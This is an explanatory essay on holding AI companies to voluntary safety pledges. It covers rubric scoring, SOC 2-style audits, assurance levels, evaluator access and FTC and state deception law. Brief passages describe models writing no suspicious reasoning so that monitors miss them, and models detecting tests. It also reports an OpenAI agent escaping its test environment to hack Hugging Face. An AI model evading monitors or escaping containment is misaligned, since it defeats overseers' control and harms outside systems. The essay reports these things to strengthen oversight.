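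The EU's AI code applies a stricter version of comply or explain to security. It lists objectives and specific safeguards that serve them. One objective is to stop unauthorised people from reading a model's stored weights, and the listed safeguards include encrypting the weights and keeping the keys on a particular type of security chip. A company that uses different hardware can depart from the list, but it must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in its report to the AI Office. Under ordinary comply or explain, the company could have no such safeguard as long as it gave its reasons.

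The code also asks companies to define clearly who manages systemic risk. It describes one arrangement, which includes a board committee and a senior risk officer who doesn't also run research or products. A company that adopts this arrangement, where appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met the measure. Others can organise themselves differently and argue that they have met it too.

Experience with corporate governance suggests that many explanations will be poor. In *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), the economists Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud examined 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the British code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations. A 2009 study led by the advisory firm RiskMetrics for the European Commission found that companies across the EU did not adequately explain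 more than 60% of their departures from recommendations.

In 2014 the Commission responded by recommending that a company explain how it has departed from the code, why, how it made the decision, what it is doing instead, and, if the departure is temporary, when it expects to comply. These points would transfer easily to AI. Suppose the signatories of the White House accord agreed that staff should review every serious monitoring alert within 24 hours, and one company allowed 72. Readers would learn nothing if the company said only that its approach reflects the particular needs of its business. An auditor could test a more specific explanation, such as that the company's software blocks the action until somebody has reviewed it, so a slower review does not let the model continue.

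Better templates would not be enough if nobody read the explanations. Shareholders can question directors or vote against them, but they may not bother while profits are good. The AI Office is in a stronger position because it has legal backing when it asks a developer for more information. The public has neither votes nor legal powers, so comply or explain in a purely voluntary accord would depend on journalists, researchers and rival companies to point out bad excuses.

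Explanations are also easier to judge when departures are rare. If five of six companies published a common figure on AI use, the sixth would stand out and need a convincing reason. It might have one, since a developer that lets people download its model and run it on their own computers often cannot see what they do with it. If all six departed from the measure, readers would have six explanations and no figures to compare, and the drafters should probably choose another measure.

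## Scoring companies against loosely worded pledges

If a company doesn't explain how it has kept a broad pledge, outsiders can write a rubric that supplies the missing detail and score the company on the public record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories this way on the eight White House pledges of 2023, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

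### How eight pledges became 30 questions

The researchers split the text of the pledges into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, with two to seven questions per pledge. The pledge on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

The researchers accepted as evidence only what each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. When a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship (o1 for OpenAI), which let them avoid arguing about which models the 2023 text covers.

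Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole group then discussed the other 117 until it reached a decision, much as the Australian nursing-home assessors compared their ratings. About half the final answers were "yes", and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the pledges and to uneven detail in the companies' documents.

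A company's overall score is the percentage of the 30 questions on which it earned a "yes". This gives a pledge with seven questions three and a half times the weight of a pledge with two. If every pledge counted equally, the mean score would fall from 53% to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google. The White House never said which pledges mattered most, so the scorers had to choose the weights as well as write the questions.

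### The results

The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fit the pledges better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done without any pledge.

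| Subject of the pledge | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Adversarial testing | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% (or 23%, as explained below) |

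Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Of the other five, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points, and Amazon and Google each earned one, so these five averaged 53%. The mean across all 16 companies was only 17%, mostly because the scorers found nothing they could accept for the other eleven.

The paper also gives a mean of 22.9% for the same pledge, and the difference of six percentage points is due entirely to Palantir's score. As far as the scorers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models and had no such weights to protect, so the pledge hardly applied to it. Palantir receives all three points by default in the detailed tables but is included in the list of eleven zeros.

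Default points also inflate the scores in the top row of the table. Companies that make no audio or images received full points for marking such content. Nvidia got four of its 15 points this way. If the scorers had left those questions out, its overall score would have been 42% instead of 50%. Leaving out questions that don't apply would be fairer, since a company shouldn't gain or lose points over a promise about a product it doesn't make.

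### What the scorers had to supply

The promises to protect children and to reward people who report weaknesses show how much scoring depends on wording.

In the 2023 text, companies commit only generally to "protecting children", so the scorers had to decide which harm this meant and what a company should do about it. They chose child sexual abuse material as the harm. They gave credit for working with specialist organisations, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and for designing services and tools that reduce misuse, but not for funding outside research.

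Eleven companies earned the point. Meta earned it for its partnerships, even though Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit helpful steps even when a company also did something that undermined those steps. Another team could have asked whether companies monitor young children's use of chatbots, which would have been just as faithful to the pledge's wording, and different companies might have passed.

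The bug bounty pledge, by contrast, is already clear about what the company has to do and what the programme has to cover. The scorers added smaller conditions, for example that a new bounty must cover the flagship model and that the public must be able to find out how to take part. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty but had not said that the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point.

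This pledge's precise wording left the scorers much less to invent, but they still set a stricter test than the companies had accepted. The text lets companies either start a new scheme or extend an existing one, but the rubric has a separate question for each route. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta satisfied one question and scored 50%, although the text, read literally, required no more. If either route had earned full marks, the mean for this pledge would have been 50% instead of 34%.

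Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would be sufficient to show a company has met it. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text short enough for the public to read. They also recommend tailoring commitments to what each company does, which would have avoided the problem with Palantir. Companies would also have to report publicly, for example six months after signing. If the drafters decide what counts as evidence before anyone signs, companies can object to the standard while it can still be changed, and scorers have less room to substitute their own.

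### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work but not disclosed it, or described it too briefly. Adobe, for example, said it conducted internal adversarial testing of its image generator, but it got no point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Amazon reported using outside testers, according to the notes on another question, but it got no point for outside testing because the criterion required a description of what those testers did.

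OpenAI scored zero on whether it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The reference beside the score is to a news report headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The report suggests that OpenAI may have been building such a programme, but the scoring rules excluded news reports as evidence.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that seven of the eight pledges did not require companies to publish anything, and that some security measures work better if attackers don't know about them. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and the companies say they support transparency. They think companies that make public commitments should volunteer evidence to provide accountability. They add that at least one company satisfied each question on weight security, so the others could probably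 reveal more without harming themselves.

This is a good defence of the method, because the public can't hold a company to account for undisclosed work. But the scores measure disclosure rather than security. The mean of 17% shows how little companies had told the public about protecting their weights by the end of 2024. Some companies that scored zero may have protected their weights very well.

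The opposite error is also possible, since a company can earn a point by describing a safeguard that works badly. A clearer rubric would have separate answers for "the company does this", "the company does not do this" and "nobody outside can tell". Readers could then see how much of a low score was due to missing public information.

### Scoring the frameworks themselves

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on what their frameworks promise rather than on their conduct. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving a company that says it "may" do something a lower score than one that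 says it "will".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The researchers accept that such low scores may be natural in a young field, since they chose a demanding benchmark. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

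The third assessment covers both documents and conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, whistleblowing and plans for existential risk. The institute gathered public material, including news reports and the results of safety tests run by others, and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, deciding themselves how to weight the indicators. The published scores are averages on the American grade-point scale, where 4.3 is an A+ and 0 is an F.

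Anthropic received a C+ (2.66), while OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The survey partly addresses the problem of silence by letting companies explain practices they have not described elsewhere. But only five companies answered, and they took the top five places. They may have had more to report, but answering also helps directly because engagement with the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not, so this indicator could easily have decided fifth place.

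### How far the rankings agree

| Company | White House pledges, evidence to December 2024 | Safety frameworks, published scores | Practices in six areas, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 (F) |

The order is similar in all three columns. Anthropic and OpenAI change places at the top, and Meta scores one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework is more explicit in modeling risks and relies less on discretionary phrases than Google DeepMind's. Eight companies appear in both the White House study and the framework study, and the correlation between the two studies' rankings of these companies is about 0.86, where 1 would mean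 an identical order.

This agreement is some evidence that the rankings do not just reflect one team's choices. It is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the assessors read many of the same documents. A large company with a big policy staff also tends to publish more, which helps it under any rubric that relies on public evidence. One exception to the agreement is AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

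The assessments agree much less on companies' scores than on their ranking. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83% for keeping its White House promises, while its framework earned 33% and its overall practice earned a C. All three results could be right, because Wang and colleagues awarded points for meeting what they considered a minimum standard, while the framework study used an aspirational one. An advertised score of 83% therefore reflects the difficulty of the criteria as much as the company's conduct.

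Rankings can also hide a decline that companies share. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. These four companies still hold the top four places because their competitors score worse. Readers need scores on the same questions over several years to notice a shared decline. The institute keeps most of its indicators stable for this purpose, but it added two in 2026, on major incidents and military use, so a lower grade could partly reflect the new questions.

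### Writing towards the score

Once a rubric is public, companies can see which sentences would earn them points. OpenAI lost a point in the White House study because its usage policies listed prohibited uses but not appropriate ones. Adding a paragraph on appropriate uses would have raised its score from 83.3% to 86.7%.

For that question, a company that published the paragraph just to earn the point would be behaving well, because it would be keeping its promise to report appropriate uses. Writing for the score is a problem when a document is only evidence of something else. Anthropic earned a point for a programme against insider threats because its policy indicates that one exists. Another company could earn the same point by adding a similar sentence to its own policy, however weak its programme was.

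Framework scores are especially easy to raise through wording alone, because the researchers took each document at face value. They calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. They also published their reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. A company could use this material to find real gaps, but it could also use it to rewrite its framework and triple its score without changing how it tests its models.

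The framework of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The paper discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write G42's framework. SaferAI knows what a good framework contains, so its advice may well have improved G42's plans. But the result shows how much a company can gain from knowing what the assessors value, and it is weak evidence on whether G42 manages risks better than Google does.

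Stelling and colleagues recognise that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. None of the three assessments shows how often companies have changed a document mainly to raise a score.

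### Rubrics that are harder to write towards

Assessors could award part of the score a year later, after checking whether the company did what its framework said. xAI would then have lost points for Grok 4. A company that added an ambitious pledge to raise its score would have to keep it or lose more than it had gained. However, cautious companies might promise less, so the rubric would still need to include some credit for ambition.

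Scorers can also rely more on evidence that companies don't write themselves. The Future of Life Institute includes results from Stanford's safety benchmarks in its scoring and looks at how companies responded to major incidents. A developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark without making it much safer in general, but doing so at least requires changing the model.

Assessors could also ask for proof of a few claims chosen at random, much as the EU code requires random samples from each test. Suppose a company claims all 30 points on a rubric and six of the claims are false. An assessor who checks five at random has about a 70% chance of picking at least one false claim. The company doesn't know which five to prepare, and it has to document far less than it would for a full check. For weight security, though, the assessor would need access to the company's internal evidence.

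Expert discretion also makes a rubric harder to exploit. The index's seven reviewers choose their own weights, so a company can't calculate how many marks another paragraph would earn. But it also can't tell exactly why it lost marks, and outsiders can't check the individual grades, which are confidential. With the framework study, by contrast, anyone can dispute a particular score and any company can copy the text that scored well. Assessors, like the drafters of a commitment, have to choose between a fixed list that people can check and a judgement that is harder to game.

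Assessors can use different methods for different questions. Where a company has promised to publish something, a public checklist works well because the document itself is what the company promised. Where it has promised to protect or test something, assessors could publish the criteria but give full marks only for claims that pass a random check or match the company's later conduct. A company that has only published a description would get partial credit, and one that refused the check would keep that credit but could not get full marks.

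## Auditing companies against broad criteria

People who score an AI company from its public documents often can't tell whether a safeguard works, but an auditor working inside the company can test it.

An auditor needs criteria for what the company should achieve. Without them, the auditor can describe what the company does but can't judge whether it is enough. The auditor also needs access to the systems, records and staff needed to find a failure, the skill to recognise one, and enough independence to report it. The report has to reach someone who will read it and can act on it, such as a director who can delay a release or a customer who can buy from a rival.

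### An auditor without criteria

Stan reports that the signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December. However, the accord contains hardly any of what an auditor needs.

Two companies can keep the same promise to hire an external auditor with very different audits. One might pay a firm to spend two weeks checking that the company has written procedures for its newest model, while the other might give an outside team six months to try to defeat the monitoring on every model it runs.

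Audit firms made similar complaints in November. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to make an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

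These firms sell the service they want defined. Schellman, which Desai runs, offers accredited AI assurance, so a rule favouring accredited firms would probably bring it business. But anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. The remedy calls for more caution, since a firm with long experience of auditing data security may know little about how AI models behave. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

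Legislators can leave the same gap. Illinois has passed a law requiring AI developers to undergo a safety audit, but Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the auditing profession the law describes does not exist. The Frontier Model Forum also finds that few organisations can rigorously assess frontier models, and that their results are difficult to compare without technical standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

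### One SOC 2 criterion, from principle to finding

Data security auditors work with broad criteria. Companies that store other firms' data run very different systems, so a single list of safeguards wouldn't suit them all. Many instead buy a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and the company chooses its own controls. An independent accounting firm judges whether those controls are suitable and whether they work.

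Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

One of the security criteria concerns who has access to a company's systems. Suppose 120 people leave a cloud company in six months, and the company commissions a Type 2 report:

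1. The criterion requires the company to remove people's access when it no longer authorises them to have it. It sets no method and no time limit.
2. The company chooses a control. Its IT department will close a departing employee's accounts within one working day.
3. The auditor judges the design of the control, and accepts that one working day is short enough. If the company had allowed itself 90 days, it could have met its own deadline every time and still failed the criterion.
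4. The auditor tests the control by picking 25 of the 120 leavers from personnel records and comparing each person's last day with the log of closed accounts.
5. The auditor finds that the company closed 23 accounts on time and two late, one of them by nine days. The report lists both failures. The company can add a response, for example that nobody used either account after its owner left.
6. The auditor decides whether the failures are serious enough to mean that the company did not meet the criterion. If they are, the auditor qualifies the overall opinion.

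Customers usually have to agree to keep the full report confidential before they can read about the controls, the tests and the failures. A bank that cares a lot about old accounts might then reject a supplier even though the auditor was satisfied.

### What SOC 2 could add to an AI commitment

Under the White House accord, a company with weak controls can pass its audit as long as the controls work "as intended". A SOC 2 auditor would also judge whether the controls are designed to meet a criterion that the company did not write. For AI, the criterion might be that the company detects a model's attempts to enter systems without authorisation in time to stop them. The auditor could then report that a control works as intended but is still inadequate.

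The criterion could also last for years. A company could replace its monitoring software every month without rewriting the commitment, and two companies with different products could choose different controls. The auditor would interpret the criterion, as a regulator does under principles-based regulation, but nobody would have to accept the auditor's interpretation unless the companies had agreed to that in advance.

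### When a working control is not enough

SOC 2 works best when people understand what a control achieves. Closing an account stops a former employee from using it, but the effects of many AI safeguards are less predictable. Suppose a company uses software to search its model's written reasoning for signs that the model is planning a break-in. An auditor could confirm that the software ran all year and that staff answered every alert on time. If the model can plan a break-in without writing anything suspicious, the software could still miss every attempt.

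Small samples can also miss rare failures. A sample of 25 gives a reasonable picture of a routine task that goes wrong 8% of the time. But if a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 sessions, an auditor who reads 25 sessions has about a one in 400 chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read roughly 30,000. Software could search that many, but auditors who used the company's own monitor would be relying on the control they were testing.

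AI models may also behave differently during a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes frontier models' growing ability to detect when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from a passed test. This problem does not affect a former employee's account.

An audit can also be right about the part of a company it covers and misleading about the rest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error. They give four ways it can happen:

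- The auditor examines the company's best-known model, while a riskier version runs inside the company or for a particular customer.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or another setting after the audit, so the product in use is no longer the one the auditor tested.
- Each part is safe alone, but a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does harm when it works through a long task with many tools.
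- The public product is secure, but the company guards its model weights poorly, and a thief could run the stolen model without any of the product's safeguards.

More frequent checks would help catch changes in settings. Desai describes a new joint offering from the AICPA and the company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This combination is sensible because it tests both the company's controls and its agents' behaviour. But a company could change its product the day after a test, and customers might wait three months for the next test.

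### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Confidence it gives | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with the option of turning off its filters; some internal documents and staff interviews | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system, but relied heavily on the company's statements | Hidden systems; differences between written policy and practice |
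| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the insides of key models; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | The auditor relied mainly on direct evidence, and repeated some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely to be true, and most concealment would come to light | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
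| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels describe how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a company that advertised an "AAL-2 audit" without giving the conclusion would tell customers very little.

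Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and funders soon began to invest heavily in the technology.

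The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 about $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year, which is a small sum for a company such as Google or Meta. Such a company would probably worry more about letting outsiders see its training methods. For a small developer, even AAL-1 could be a serious expense.

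The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain work if auditing became normal. But the contributors are candid about what the cheaper audits would miss, which they might have left out of a purely commercial pitch.

The signatories of the White House accord could use the levels without waiting for a complete set of criteria. If a company named its auditor and the intended level in January, customers would know whether to expect a quick look at one product or months of work across the company. They still wouldn't know what counts as good enough, because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI.

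The auditor's report should also help readers avoid overinterpreting it. Brundage and colleagues want it to state the scope, anything the auditor left out, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning. Directors and sometimes regulators would get the full text, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. OpenAI similarly recommends that evaluation reports specify which claim a test was meant to support. For example, a test of whether a model can write a working cyberattack shows little about whether the company would notice a customer using the model to write one.

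### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company normally chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who depends on that company for future work has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

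Other professions use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees to judge when one client has become too important. Frontier AI has so few developers that such a benchmark would be hard to apply. If one specialist firm audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees and had no other clients, each company would provide about 17% of its income, which is over both limits. The firm could reduce that share by auditing smaller AI companies or doing other work, but selling advice to the companies it audits would create a different conflict of interest. Desai points out that an auditor who helped design a control is a doubtful judge of whether it works.

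Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want an oversight body that could inspect audits and bar bad auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors. They urge the field to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend directly on the audited company. Signatories could, for example, pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. A company could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, though it could still leave the scheme.

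### Who controls what evaluators learn

Even an independent auditor depends on the company for information. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. That statement helps readers judge the published text, but the investigators had little time to find out what information to request.

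OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the end of September, and the reasons are in dispute. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

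The three former employees reject that account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT department never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

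Outsiders can't tell from the public statements whether OpenAI's dismissals were justified. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and OpenAI may be unable to publish the evidence without exposing more of it. But even if the dismissals were justified, staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible, and the evaluator could lose useful information.

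In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the pilot of embedded assessments. The four groups' level of access is still in dispute. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the November terms fall short of that.

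The published terms of Apollo's work with OpenAI show how a company and an evaluator can divide control over what gets reported. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

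These are fairly good terms for an evaluator, because readers can at least learn that something is missing. METR can also set its own priorities, but only within the training run that the agreement covers, which is OpenAI's largest of its kind so far. Goodfire is less independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but it is awkward for an evaluator to criticise a company that might buy it.

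In October, the legal scholar Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the approach to independent evaluations in Anthropic's pledge would create meaningful oversight. Access equal to an employee's would let evaluators see much more than most do now. But a company that lets evaluators in can usually also end the arrangement, so whether the oversight is meaningful depends partly on who can remove them and whether they can publish their findings before they leave.

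A company could commit to giving its auditor a list of staff who may answer questions freely, and to not punishing them for honest answers within agreed confidentiality rules. If the company dismissed or reassigned someone on the list, it would tell the auditor within a week and provide a replacement. The auditor could still ask to interview the person who had left. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could count the refusal against it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

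## Enforcing a voluntary promise

An auditor can report that a company broke a promise, but can't fine the company or stop a release. Courts and regulators sometimes can. A company can break the law by misleading people with a promise, even one it didn't have to make.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

US federal law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC enforces the ban. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out the three elements of a case. For a company that promises "we test every model before release", they work as follows:

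1. The company has said, left out or done something that is likely to mislead. The promise is an express claim, so its own words establish its meaning. The FTC would need evidence that the company released a model untested, but not that the promise had actually deceived anyone.
2. The claim would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A company isn't liable for foolish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.
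3. The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choices about the product. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve safety.

A case against a company for saying "we take safety seriously" would probably fail because the claim is unlikely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC generally doesn't bring cases over honest opinions or boasts that ordinary customers don't believe.

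| Statement | What would make it false | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | The company does not honestly hold this opinion | Perhaps internal messages, if they are very frank |
| "Our model is safe" | The model has dangers that a reasonable customer would not expect | Proof of a serious danger, followed by an argument over "safe" |
| "We test every model before release" | The company released one model untested | Release dates and test records |
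| "An outside laboratory tests every model before release" | The company released one model that no outside laboratory had tested | The same records, and the laboratory's own |

A company could try to keep the promise to test by running a five-minute check. But the FTC considers the overall impression a claim makes, and an ordinary customer would probably assume that the test could find a serious fault. Deception law can therefore prohibit some of the creative compliance that a literal reading would allow. Vague wording doesn't always protect a company either. The FTC once rejected a seller's argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was just a boast, because the phrase lent weight to other grossly exaggerated claims.

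Four days after the 2023 White House pledges, the legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. The agency had already brought many cases against companies that falsely said they followed Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The commentary judged the pledges on testing and public reporting specific enough for the FTC to act on, but many of the others vague or about future actions. It acknowledged that companies had settled most of the FTC's privacy cases, leaving judges few chances to rule on the limits of this argument.

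The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over misleading privacy assurances to users of Apple's browser, which the FTC could demand because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. An AI company that broke a testing pledge for the first time might face only years of supervision, though it could then face a large fine if it broke the pledge again.

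### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI became public one day after the White House accord was signed, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The agency had started the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so it was not a response to the accord.

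On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. It wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Investigators could use the marketing materials to compare what each company told customers with its own records.

In the latest reported step, on 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites an FTC spokesperson as saying that people at other AI companies have received similar demands. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. It has not said which statements, if any, it considers deceptive, and it may not bring a case.

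State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws, and some have moved faster. In August, several of them wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) disputes the company's description of its testing environment as secure and isolated, stating, "It was not." An agent had escaped through a software flaw and reached the internet. Calling an environment "isolated" is a factual claim that a single escape can disprove. The company could have defended "robust", the accord's word for internal controls, much more easily.

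Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while it knew of serious risks. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has age-specific protections. Florida had sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a "Not so" in response to OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

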